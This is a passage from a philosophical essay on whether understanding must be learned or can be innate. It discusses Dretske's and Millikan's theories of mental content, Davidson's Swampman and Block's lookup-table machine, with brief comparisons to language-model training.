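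There are good reasons to think training is more like an individual's learning than like evolution. The researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that evolution is a bad analogy for training. The animals of one generation together go through billions of steps of learning, then die without passing what they learned into their genes. Training keeps the result of every step in the same network, as a brain keeps what it learns. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different problem with the analogy in a conversation with Andrej Karpathy, which thezvi summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, so evolution can hardly be storing facts about the world in it. Patel thinks evolution passes on a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining produces the knowledge itself. Karpathy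 agreed that DNA compresses a great deal, including ways of learning.

Pandey and colleagues think the contrast is overdrawn, because learning and evolution both fit something to its surroundings by variation and selection. In a network, the many random connections are the variation, and experience strengthens some and weakens others. The likeness is loose, because mutations occur without regard to what would help, while the usual training method calculates which way to change each connection to reduce the error. Marcus objects more generally to calling evolution a kind of learning. He argues that if the word covers both, one might as well say that rocks have learned their shape, and Locke and Plato no longer disagree.

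Karpathy ultimately thinks pretraining is neither. He says developers are summoning ghosts, by which he means imitations distilled from what people have written, and he suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. Text is an odd thing to learn from because it already contains what millions of people found out during their lives, and no chick has anything like it.

For the networks raised in a chick's chamber, the design and the learning rule stand in for what the chick inherits, and the pictures stand in for what it sees in its first days. A language model is harder to compare with an animal. By the working definition, its knowledge is learned, because training changed the network in response to information in the text. But developers then make many copies of the trained network, and each copy starts with knowledge that it did not acquire itself, as a chick does when it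 hatches. Whether to call that knowledge innate depends on whether each copy counts as a new individual.

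## Does an ability have to be learned to count as understanding?

A rat can learn to press a lever when a light comes on, because pressing it then brings food. A goose reaches for an egg outside her nest without having learned to. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought this difference matters a great deal. In his view, the rat presses the lever because of what a state of its brain means, but instinctive acts like the goose's don't have this kind of explanation.

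Philosophers call what a state represents its content. If Fred believes there is beer in the fridge, the content of his belief is that there is beer in the fridge, even if someone has drunk it. A creature could hardly understand anything without states that have content, though having them is not enough for understanding. So if only learned states had content, understanding would have to be learned. In 1986 Dretske defended something close to the view that only learned states have content, and in 1988 he defended a weaker claim.

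### From indicating to representing

Dretske starts from the idea that some things reliably occur with others. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he explains that a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal raises the probability that it is true to 1. A working fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank, because the needle would be in a different position if the tank were empty.

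Dretske insisted on a probability of 1 because anything less would allow information to be lost from one signal to the next. If 0.9 were enough, one signal might make it 0.91 probable that a second signal had occurred, and the second might make it 0.91 probable that there was petrol. The first signal might then make it only about 0.83 probable that there was petrol, even though each link met the 0.9 threshold. Because springs weaken and wires break, Dretske calculates the probability on the assumption that the equipment is working.

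He later called this relation indication. An indicator usually indicates many things at once. In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) give the example of a tree with an unusually wide fifth ring. The ring indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year and, if the tree stood in a dry place, that a lot of rain fell that year.

Dretske needed more than indication to explain belief, because beliefs can be false and indication cannot. If the tank is empty, a fuel gauge does not indicate that there is petrol in it, even if the needle points to full. He therefore proposed that a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can represent something falsely. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use blue for water, even if one of them has put it in a desert by mistake.

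Nobody assigns functions to states of the brain, but Dretske thought that learning could give them functions. When a child learns what a bird is, adults show her birds and other things and correct her mistakes, until some state of her brain responds to birds. If she then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state has occurred without a bird, and she has a false belief.

### Bacteria led astray

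Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes how Dretske used this case in 1986 to ask whether there can be mistakes in nature without learning.

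If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bacteria are mistaken. But the magnets' function could equally be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, since this is how they lead bacteria to the mud. In that case the magnets have worked perfectly, and the bacteria are merely unlucky. A second way of finding the mud, such as a light sensor, would not settle what the bacteria represent, because they might then be representing "magnetic north or dim light".

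Dretske's solution was that a creature represents something definite only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A dog can learn that a footstep, a rustling bag or the click of a cupboard means food, and it could always learn more signs. No fixed list covers all the signs that could trigger the dog's internal state, so the state must be about the food.

The 1986 theory rules out too much. We see a chair as a solid object across the room, not as a pattern of light, and that is why we walk over to sit on it. Much of the machinery that lets us see this way is probably innate, and it can get things wrong, as it did in the chicks raised in the unnatural world. Yet if experience could not extend or change how the chicks kept track of hidden objects, the theory implausibly implies that they represented nothing definite about where their object was, and so were not wrong about it.

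In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a condition for content in general. He now required it only for the kind of content that explains what an animal does. This allows the chicks to be wrong, but it brings back the question he raised about the bacteria. He still needed to explain why an innate visual state is about a chair rather than the light coming from it.

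### Why the animal is wired that way

The 1988 argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself as the day gets warmer. Heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever explains why someone connected the thermostat to the door, such as wanting to cool the house.

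Dretske thinks that an animal's nerves and muscles trigger its movements, and that biologists can in principle describe this process completely. The content of its states can help to explain why its nerves have the connections they do. In the case of the rat, this happens in four steps:

1. Before training, some state of the rat's brain, which Dretske calls C, occurs whenever the light is on. It indicates the light, but it has no effect on the rat's paw.
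2. The rat sometimes presses the lever by accident, and food arrives if the light is on at the time.
3. Because the food depends on the light, the connection between C and pressing gets stronger. States that go with other things, such as a noise outside, do not gain control of the paw in this way.
4. C now makes the rat press the lever, and it does so because it indicated the light. It has thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, so it represents the light.

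The rat now has what Dretske calls a belief, or at least a proto-belief, that the light is on. Lockery and Stich found that this account fit well with what neuroscientists knew about learning. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout on its body. If experimenters repeatedly activate one of the siphon's sensory neurons while shocking the slug's tail, that neuron comes to produce a stronger withdrawal, but a neuron not paired with the shock does not. The change occurs in the connection between the sensory neuron and the neurons that move the gill, as Dretske's account would suggest.

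When the goose sees an egg outside the nest, some state of her brain presumably occurs and makes her reach for it. That state would make her reach even if no egg had ever been present when it occurred. She has the connection because states of the same kind occurred in her ancestors when there were stray eggs, and the ancestors that reached for those eggs left more descendants. By contrast, a rat whose food arrived at random, regardless of the light, would not have developed its connection. On Dretske's view, then, what the rat's own state indicated explains its wiring, but what the goose's own state indicates does not explain hers.

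This relies on Elliott Sober's claim that natural selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. If a choir holds auditions, its members will all be able to sing in tune, but the auditions do not explain why any one of them can. Similarly, natural selection explains why there are geese that reach for eggs rather than geese that don't, but on Sober's view it does not explain why a particular goose does. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) defends Sober's claim against one critic.

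### Does the content do any explaining?

The argument may be weakest in its claim about the rat. Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that C represents the light only once it has the function of indicating the light, and that it acquires this function by coming to control the paw. The connection between C and the paw is already in place by the time C has any content, so the content cannot explain how the connection formed. It formed because C correlated with the light during training.

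One reply is that the content still matters as a pointer to those past facts, but Ludwig asks why we should not just mention the facts themselves. I think he is right, and his objection also reduces the contrast with instinct. In the rat, the explanation is a past correlation between a brain state and a light, and in the goose, it is one between brain states and eggs. The correlations occurred in different animals, which is a real difference, but the content of a state is not the explanation in either case.

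Ludwig's other main objection is that beliefs are flexible. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back or start planning your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. The rat's training connects C to one movement, which explains why C causes that movement but not how a belief can lead to many different actions. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a role alongside other states rather than a link to one movement, but then reward for a particular movement is no longer a good model of how the state gets its role.

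Others thought Dretske had answered the wrong question. According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics wanted to know how a belief's content contributes each time someone acts on it, whereas Dretske had explained why beliefs of a given type cause movements of a given type. He still defended his answer in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), comparing an animal's wiring to the hardware and programming that make a cursor move when someone moves the mouse.

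### The monarch and the viceroy

Lockery and Stich accept that Dretske has found something useful for explaining animal behaviour, but they deny that it is much like human belief. They use Dretske's own example of monarch butterflies, which store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat. A bird that has eaten a few monarchs learns to avoid them. It also avoids viceroys, which are harmless in this example, because they look so much like monarchs.

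Before the bird learned anything, it had some state C that occurred whenever it saw a monarch. But C also occurred when it saw a viceroy or the occasional monarch that didn't taste foul. What does C represent once the bird has learned?

On Dretske's account, if the bird learned because its internal state C indicated a certain thing, then C represents that thing. Only foul-tasting monarchs punished the bird, so C should represent foul-tasting monarchs. Lockery and Stich apply the same reasoning to a rat that only sometimes gets food when it presses a lever while a light is on. The rat's state would then represent only the flashes that went with food, which seems wrong. Surely the rat has learned about the light, and this is why it keeps pressing when no food comes.

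The rat's inability to tell one flash from another does not show that C represents everything that sets it off. By the same reasoning, the bird's state would represent both viceroys and monarchs, since the bird cannot tell them apart either. A state that represents everything that sets it off can never be false, and functions were introduced to account for the possibility of falsehood.

Human beliefs are much more specific. Fred can believe that there is beer in the fridge without believing that there is ale. He can believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond even if he could not tell a diamond from a fake. Lockery and Stich conclude that learning by reward and punishment cannot determine contents this specific.

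The bird's training supports the other two answers at least as well as the one most people would give, which is that C represents monarchs and the bird is wrong about viceroys. This undermines the idea that learning gives states a more definite meaning than natural selection does. Although the bird learned, its state might represent any of three classes of butterfly, just as the bacteria's might represent mud or magnetism.

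### What a frog represents

Ruth Millikan thinks that natural selection can give a state content just as well as learning can. She sees a representation as a message between a producer and a user that evolution or learning has fitted to each other. They can be two animals or two parts of the same animal. The content depends on what had to be true for the user's response to do what it was selected for, on the occasions when it succeeded.

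Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers when danger was nearby at that moment, and otherwise wasted their energy. So a slap represents danger at that place and time. The bee's dance has richer content because its angle and duration also vary. In the past, bees that followed a dance benefited when there was nectar at the place matching its angle and duration, so each dance represents nectar at a particular distance and direction.

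David Papineau, another defender of this approach, uses monkeys' alarm calls as an example in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into the trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. These are the right responses to leopards, eagles and snakes, so the calls represent those animals.

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The parts of the frog that catch prey exist because they fed its ancestors, which happened only when the target was food. On Millikan's theory the frog's visual state therefore represents food, and a frog that swallows an airgun pellet has misrepresented the pellet as food. The theory also answers Dretske's question about the chair and the light, because the frog's ancestors got their food from flies, not from the light that flies reflect.

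*Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, by Roche and Sober, shows how natural selection could leave an animal with false beliefs. It imagines two frogs. The first does not distinguish flies from pellets and eats both, so it is never wrong about what it has seen. The second tries to tell them apart and sometimes confuses them. Suppose that five-eighths of the things the frogs meet are pellets and one-eighth are flies, and that eating a pellet lowers fitness by 80 units while eating a fly raises it by 2.

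The second frog does better even if it mistakes nine out of ten pellets for flies and nine out of ten flies for pellets. It avoids a tenth of the pellets, which saves an average of 5 units per object (80 × 5/8 × 1/10). It misses nine-tenths of the flies, which loses about 0.2 (2 × 1/8 × 9/10). So selection can favour a frog that is often wrong over one that is never wrong, if drawing a useful distinction means making those errors.

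Karen Neander disagreed that the frog represents food. She argued that a frog's eyes cannot detect whether something is nutritious, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for responding to nutrition. It favoured them for responding to small, dark, moving things, and on her theory this is what the frog's state represents. On this view, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at its own leg has made one.

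Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to make a similar point. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

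Millikan's theory implies that the state represents a place without snorfs. Pietroski objects that kimus may never have seen a snorf, and would join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts the implication, but replies that what a state represents need not be what causes it. A tortoise, for example, cannot see that a plant is nutritious either.

Her reply makes sense as a view about what the state is for. But "no snorf here" looks like one of Dennett's free-floating rationales, a good reason that the kimu itself does not have. If we count it as the content of the kimu's state, then the kimu can have a state with that content without grasping the danger at all.

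Tyler Burge thinks theories like Millikan's attribute content to far too many things, including plants and bacteria. He would reserve it for creatures whose senses correct for changing conditions, for instance by registering an object as the same size when it moves away. Peter Schulte has shown how a theory based on selection could adopt this requirement. Even then, many innate states would have content, because an animal can meet the requirement without having learned to make the corrections.

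Another objection applies to both Dretske and Millikan. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks it possible that nothing is really coloured and that colour experience misleads us all in the same way every time. Such an error would be hard to explain if our mental states get their content from what they reliably occur with, or occurred with when they were useful.

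### Concepts that no ancestor had

Millikan's theory works best for states that an animal inherits, such as a frog's response to prey, and less well for learned ones, such as people's beliefs about protons. In *Learning and Selection* (2008), Justine Kingsbury points out that natural selection may have given us a tendency to believe we are in danger when a dog growls nearby. But it cannot have given us a tendency to believe we are eating a jaffa when we eat one, because our distant ancestors never encountered these sweets.

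Papineau answers that learning is a kind of selection, so a learned belief can get a function from the learning. Kingsbury tests this against a general account of selection, in which things make varying copies of themselves and some leave more copies than others because of how they fare in their surroundings. Waves that grind soft rocks into sand and leave the hard ones sort the rocks, but they don't select them in this sense, because rocks don't make copies of themselves. The sorting doesn't give a rock's hardness the function of helping it survive the waves.

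A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food fits the account fairly well. It tries many things, and it pecks the button more often because doing so brings food. Papineau describes a child learning the word "blue" similarly, with approval from adults as the reward. But infants sort things by colour at four months, long before anyone can reward them for it, and children learn words well without such rewards.

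Trial and error in the garden also resembles selection, except that the winning idea has no descendants. A gardener tries two kinds of tomato, keeps the better one, changes the soil, and after five years has a method that works. Each new idea modifies an earlier one that did well, as if descended from it, but she stops modifying the one that wins. Kingsbury thinks a defender could answer this objection by counting each year's planting as a copy of the last.

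No such fix exists for most of what people learn. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually just believes it, without first trying other answers such as London or Madrid, and the belief may never benefit her.

Kingsbury argues against the suggestion that learning selects concepts and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts in them. She replies that a whole does not get a function just because its parts have functions. If a handle, a cog and a blade from other devices fell together by accident and happened to open cans, each part would have a function, but the whole thing would not. She leaves open that beliefs might get their content directly from their concepts, without having functions of their own.

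Millikan has a different answer. An octopus changes its skin to match its background. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that does this, and the mechanism can produce a new pattern to match a background that no octopus has ever seen. The new pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus. In the same way, people may have inherited mechanisms for learning to recognise faces. When such a mechanism forms a concept of someone born last year, that concept has the function of picking out that person.

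I find this persuasive for faces and kinds of animal, where it is easy to imagine what the inherited mechanism was for. It is much less clear which mechanism has the function of producing concepts of democracy or protons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most serious objection to such theories, but notes that no other scientific theory of content explains these concepts either.

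If Millikan's answer works, learned concepts get their content from innate mechanisms, so it would be strange to hold that only learned states can have content.

### What content leaves open

Philosophers disagree about how far these theories have succeeded. A contributor to the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes meeting philosophers linked to Rutgers University who considered it accepted wisdom that the whole project had failed, but the contributor thought it had made important progress.

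A complete theory of content would specify what an animal's state is about and when that state is wrong, but not what the animal understands. A frog can swallow a pellet without noticing its mistake, and noticing errors is one of the four abilities that make up understanding. Similarly, on Millikan's theory, the magnets in a bacterium can represent low-oxygen mud, but the bacterium does not understand anything about mud.

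Learning an ability is not enough to make it understanding. Dretske's rat has a learned state with content, but it may know only that pressing works when the light is on, just as a pupil dividing fractions may know only that turning the second one upside down gives the right answer. If the light started to come on after the food instead of before it, the rat would need more training. A person who understood that the light signalled food could work out at once that it was no longer useful as a signal.

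Dretske might answer that this is too much to ask, and that what matters is whether the animal acts for reasons of its own. This has some force, since the rat's behavior comes from things that happened to it, while the goose's comes from things that happened to other geese. But two people can do the same sum with equal understanding when one worked out the method and the other learned it from a teacher, so a reason can be someone's own even if it came from elsewhere. The important thing is whether she can use it, for instance to spot a mistake or solve a new kind of problem.

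Ludwig's example of the insult suggests looking for beliefs that can combine with many others and lead to a different action in each case. Such a belief gives its owner much more than a link between one state and one movement does. Whether a state can combine with others in this way depends on how the mind is organised now, so the state could have been there from birth. On most theories that tie content to a history of selection, however, a being with no history, such as the philosophers' imaginary Swampman, would have no beliefs to combine.

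## Would a being with no history understand anything?

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him, made of different molecules. This copy, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

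Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts. He cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he did not learn the word "house" from anyone talking about houses. Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in the same condition, but it is sunburn only if the sun caused it. He held that two people can likewise be physically identical and differ in what they think.

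Ruth Millikan had described an accidental double three years earlier and also denied that it would have beliefs. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan explains that Davidson was worried by the double's lack of a developmental history, whereas she was worried mainly by its lack of an evolutionary history. On her theory, content depends on what natural selection favoured, and selection has never acted on anything that led to Swampman.

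### What Swampman can do

If content requires a selection history, Swampman understands nothing. Understanding requires the ability to predict, and a prediction can turn out false, so a being whose states have no content cannot predict anything. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept because Swampman seems to have all four of the abilities that make up understanding. If he stacks blocks, he will shift a long plank until it balances, and he will say sensible things about why his last tower fell.

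David Papineau defends the historical view, but he states the case against it forcefully in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022). He says that we attribute content to a frog's visual state to explain when its tongue will catch something, and not only when the tongue will shoot out. Whether the tongue catches something seems to depend on what frogs and flies are like now. The past may have caused the frog's visual state without being part of what makes that state a representation.

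Some theories of content therefore leave history out. According to one, a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, by Bence Nanay, in which a trait's function is whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, even if it has never done so. Critics have attacked Nanay's account of function, but either theory would allow Swampman to have beliefs as soon as he forms.

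Swampman also raises a moral problem. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau recalls a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asking whether it would be all right to kill Swampman and eat him. Papineau first thought of answering that Swampman might be conscious even if he had no beliefs, but Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Killing a person is worse because people make plans and form relationships, which Swampman could not do if his mental states had no content.

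### Is Swampman like fake water?

Defenders of the historical view often reply that they are proposing a theory of what beliefs are, not analysing what people mean by "belief". They compare this to chemists' discovery that water is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but was made of something else would not be water, even if everyone who drank it thought it was. Likewise, Swampman might have something that only looks like belief.

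In 2001 Papineau used the comparison more cautiously. He said that theories of content are about the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman does not threaten them, though the historical theory would be false if there were many real Swampmen. He could also agree that eating Swampman would be wrong, because our moral concern is with the role that beliefs and desires play in someone's life, whatever states fill that role.

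But real creatures can raise a similar problem. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, describes an animal that acquires a new inner state by mutation, one that occurs whenever some useful thing is nearby and makes the animal respond well to it. Her offspring inherit the state and behave as she did. On the historical theory, the offspring's state has content because selection has favoured it, but the mother's does not. A defender might accept this for a very simple animal. Still, every inherited kind of representation must have had a first owner, so such cases really occur. Papineau had allowed only that a theory can absorb a limited number of exceptions.

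By 2022 he held the bolder view that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent". He was answering Peter Schulte, who had argued that the comparison with water fails. Schulte's reason was that being H2O explains why water behaves as it does, but a history of selection does not explain what a brain does now, since Swampman's brain does the same things without one.

Papineau replied that we should ask why the features of a kind go together. Swallows, dragonflies and insect-eating bats all have sharp senses and can swoop, because natural selection has shaped each of them to catch insects in the air. Systems that represent things have also evolved many times and share features. For instance, they can usually identify the same thing under varied conditions, and they adjust their responses through conditioning. Selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances explains why these features go together,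 so Papineau takes such selection to be the essence of representation.

This explains well why there are many such systems and why they are alike, but it is less convincing as an account of what each one is. Papineau accepts that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one. By that standard, a swallow created by lightning would not be an aerial insectivore even while catching and eating flies on the wing. He also grants that history may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. So even if he is right about the word "representation", it remains open whether Swampman understands why towers fall.

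Millikan's version is stricter. She thinks a science needs a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that studying a few tells us about the rest. Humans are alike because their genes are copies of earlier genes and selection weeds out harmful changes. Swampman, by contrast, is like Davidson because they have the same inner structure. If humans salivate, we can infer that Davidson does, and if Davidson does, we can infer that Swampman does. Millikan accepts these inferences but denies that any empirical science covers both humans and Swampman.

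That seems too strict. A doctor who treated Swampman as a human patient would succeed and would know why, since Swampman's body is the same as one that human medicine already covers. Although Swampman came into existence by accident, it is no accident that what works for Davidson also works for him.

### A model with nothing to copy

Dan Ryder accepts the comparison with water but tries to make the conclusion less surprising. In *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, he imagines a machine that takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and fills it with plastic. If someone puts in a hat, the machine makes a small model of that hat. If the machine breaks down and produces a blob that looks like Elvis Presley, the blob is not a model of Elvis, because nobody put Elvis in.

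Ryder thinks the cerebral cortex is a machine for making models. On his view, experience imprints the world's regularities on the cortex, and what a group of cells represents depends on what served as its template. Swampman's cells had no templates, so on this view they represent nothing. They match Davidson's house only by coincidence, as a mark on a piece of toast may match someone's face.

On this view, Swampman can still use his inner structures, in the same way that a hiker who found a rock shaped like Davidson's house could use it to work out the layout of the house. Observers could therefore assign contents to Swampman's states for practical purposes. Ryder even allows that Swampman has beliefs and desires, because he defines these by their causal roles in the mind, but he thinks they would not be true or false in the ordinary sense.

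He supports this with the example of Swampwoman, an accidental and rather poor copy of Millikan who behaves oddly. If someone scrambled Millikan's own brain until it matched Swampwoman's, we would say that Millikan now had many false beliefs about her family and her cats. We would be less inclined to say this of Swampwoman, who has never met them.

The example is persuasive about Millikan's own cats, but less so about cats in general or about how things fall. If Swampwoman kept letting go of cups and was astonished each time one fell to the floor, it would be natural to say that she was wrong about cups. Ryder also says that his argument depends on his theory of the cortex, or a similar one, being correct. The theory fits learned states better than innate ones. He allows that evolution may have adjusted the cortex, but if a chick inherits its expectation about hidden objects, that expectation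 was not modeled on anything in the chick's own life.

### Could Swampman learn to think?

Davidson thought that Swampman, a being created by accident, could come to think once he had built up a history with the things around him. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, argues that this would take very little time. Suppose Swampman forms just as the man he duplicates is about to wave away a fly, and there happens to be a fly near Swampman too. He starts to wave, but he keeps waving only because he sees the fly, which he follows with his eyes. By then, Lalor says, the states that control his hand are about the fly.

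To show that contact matters, Lalor imagines Swampman moving from planet to planet too fast to finish looking at anything. Each planet has a different species that looks like a fly. Lalor thinks Swampman's states would not be about any of these species, because he is not tied to any one place.

Millikan and Karen Neander hold that Swampman can only do something that resembles learning, because real learning depends on mechanisms that get their functions from natural selection. But if he walks to the library, finds that it has moved and goes straight to the new building the next day, it is hard to see how this falls short of learning. Dretske's account is more favorable to Swampman, because it allows a state to get its function from learning during an individual's life.

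Lalor's proposal has a different weakness. Almost everything that allows Swampman to track a fly and guess where it will go next is in place before he sees one. If his states gain content within a second, his existing organisation must mostly explain why. The contact adds a connection with that fly. Meeting Davidson's friends would similarly connect him with them, although he would be wrong to think that he remembered them.

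### If only present organisation counts

The simplest alternative is that two beings organised in the same way understand the same things, whatever their pasts. Millikan's best argument against this is that Swampman's dispositions don't settle what his thoughts are about. Suppose one of his states is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to have it when he sees her. He is also disposed to have it when he sees her sister in poor light, or a stranger in Australia who looks just like her, but not when she wears a good disguise. We would like to say that these are not normal conditions for recognising her. We can work out which conditions are normal for Davidson from how he learned to recognise her, but Swampman never learned to.

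Having no history is a serious problem for thoughts about particular people and places. Papineau doubts that Swampman could represent Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column, though he thinks it would seem odd to deny that Swampman could represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. The lack of history matters less for understanding why towers fall, since that does not depend on acquaintance with any one tower. History also does not always settle what a state is about. When a bird has learned to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies, philosophers still disagree about which butterflies its state represents.

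Even if present organisation is what counts, sensible behaviour is not enough, as Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was criticising a view derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. On that view, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent, by which Block means that it has thought or reason.

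Block imagined a team of programmers listing every conversation that someone could type in an hour and storing in a machine those in which one side's remarks are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The programmers could base its answers on what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then talk as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

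Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go in 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a merely possible machine is enough to refute. Papineau argued in 2001, in reply to the Swampman case, that merely possible cases don't matter to an empirical theory. The two replies are compatible, because Block's opponents were offering a definition, not an empirical theory.

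*Psychologism and Behaviorism* considers the objection that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner processes, shows that it is not intelligent. The machine could not discuss yesterday's news if the programmers finished their list last year. But as Block says, someone who had been on a desert island could not discuss the news either, and we would still think that person intelligent.

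If asked about towers of blocks, Block's machine would predict which ones fall, deal with planks and glue, and explain its answers. It could pass a spoken test of all four abilities. But each answer is stored as a separate entry. If someone deleted the entries about planks, the machine could not work out the missing answers from its entries about cubes, as a child who understood balance could.

### Four ways to get a table

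Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its answers, not because programmers wrote them. He can seem to suggest otherwise when he says that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers, and when he compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He also says that we need a partly "etiological" notion of intelligent behaviour, meaning one that considers causes, but the causes he means are the processes that produce each answer. In a footnote he says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He also thinks that a machine designed by people could have intelligence of its own if its makers equipped it to learn and solve problems.

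Natural selection could also produce a table, though a much smaller one. An animal might inherit a list of situations with a response to each, because ancestors with those responses left more offspring. The list would have the kind of history that Millikan requires, and its entries might have content. But the animal would do badly in any situation the list left out, as the goose does when her egg disappears.

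Someone can also learn a table of replies. Block mentions a person who understands only English but memorises replies in Chinese. She may have worked hard and learned every reply from experience, but she still does not understand the conversation.

So a lack of history is not the only reason a lookup table made by chance doesn't understand, since a table with a history doesn't understand either. This is awkward for the historical view, which holds that content requires a history of selection. Suppose lightning made both Swampman and a copy of Block's machine. On this view, neither has any thoughts, and there is no reason to think Swampman is closer to understanding than the machine, even though he would work out his answers as Davidson does and the machine would look them up.

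History does affect how far we should trust a table. If careful programmers wrote it, a hundred good answers are a reason to expect another. If it evolved, we should expect good responses in situations like those the being's ancestors faced. If we knew that chance had filled in every entry separately, a hundred good answers would be no evidence about the next one.

A being's history also helps us tell whether it is a lookup table or something better. No species or individual could encounter more than a tiny fraction of the 10^1500 possible conversations, so anything that evolved or learned and can still handle almost any conversation must have some way to generalize from the cases it has encountered to new ones.

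### History as part of understanding, or as evidence for it

Arguments about Swampman often confuse two claims. One is that a state counts as understanding partly because it has the right kind of past, just as a burn counts as a sunburn partly because the sun caused it. The other is that such a past is good evidence of understanding. If we already knew everything about how a being is organised now, learning about its past could tell us more about whether it understands only if history were part of understanding and not just evidence for it.

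The claim about evidence is very plausible. Lalor points out that for Swampman to get by, his eyes must suit the way light travels through our air, his lungs must suit its oxygen, his legs must suit the ground, and his speech must follow the grammar of the people he meets. In the real world, so many things fit together only because evolution or learning made them fit. Millikan reports that biologists laugh at Swampman because large organic molecules form only through long chains of reactions in the right order.

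Some philosophers think we are inclined to credit Swampman with thoughts out of habit. Everything we have met that looks designed for a purpose has a history that gave it that purpose, so we assume the same of him. But the same habit could explain an inclination to deny him thoughts. Everyone we have known to understand anything also had a past, so we may think a past is part of understanding when the two have only occurred together.

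Some abilities related to understanding do require a history. Nobody can remember a wedding that happened before he existed, however vividly he imagines it, and a being with no past cannot recognise an old friend. History may also matter to whether something has gone wrong. Lalor imagines a man having a heart attack just as lightning makes a copy of him, including the clot. The man's heart is failing to do what hearts evolved to do, but on the historical view nothing is wrong with the copy's heart, because it was never supposed to do anything.

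Defenders of the historical view would say that Swampman cannot be mistaken, because he has no history. Yet he does not seem to need ancestors to find out that he was mistaken. He expects the tower to stand, sees it fall, and builds the next one differently. The defenders can reply that calling his state an expectation already assumes that it has content, which they deny. That is fair, but it commits them to saying that a being who corrects himself in every way Davidson would has never been wrong about anything. "Understanding" seems to be more like "burnt" than "sunburnt", which specifies a cause. We use "understanding" for what someone can do now, so Swampman probably understands towers from the moment he forms.

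Outside thought experiments, nobody knows everything about how a mind is organised, so its past remains useful evidence of what it understands. But a long history of selection is mainly evidence of competence. A digger wasp's ancestors successfully stocked their nests with food for many generations. This is strong evidence that she will do it well, but weak evidence that she knows what the food is for.

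## If origin does not decide, which abilities show understanding?

We have to judge whether a creature understands what it is doing by what it can do now. Philosophers and psychologists most often look for four signs of understanding: the creature changes its mind when the evidence goes against it, copes with new cases, combines different things it knows, and can use or give explanations. None of these signs is defined by learning, but many people suspect that innate abilities cannot show them.

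### Changing one's mind

Some philosophers hold that believing something requires being able to change your mind about it. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that a believer must be able, with her current mental abilities, to revise a belief when she meets relevant counter-evidence. If she can't, she is in some other state, such as supposing or pretending. A stubborn person who could change her mind but won't still has a belief. Helton notes in *The Revisability View of Belief* that many philosophers think beliefs must respond to evidence in some way.

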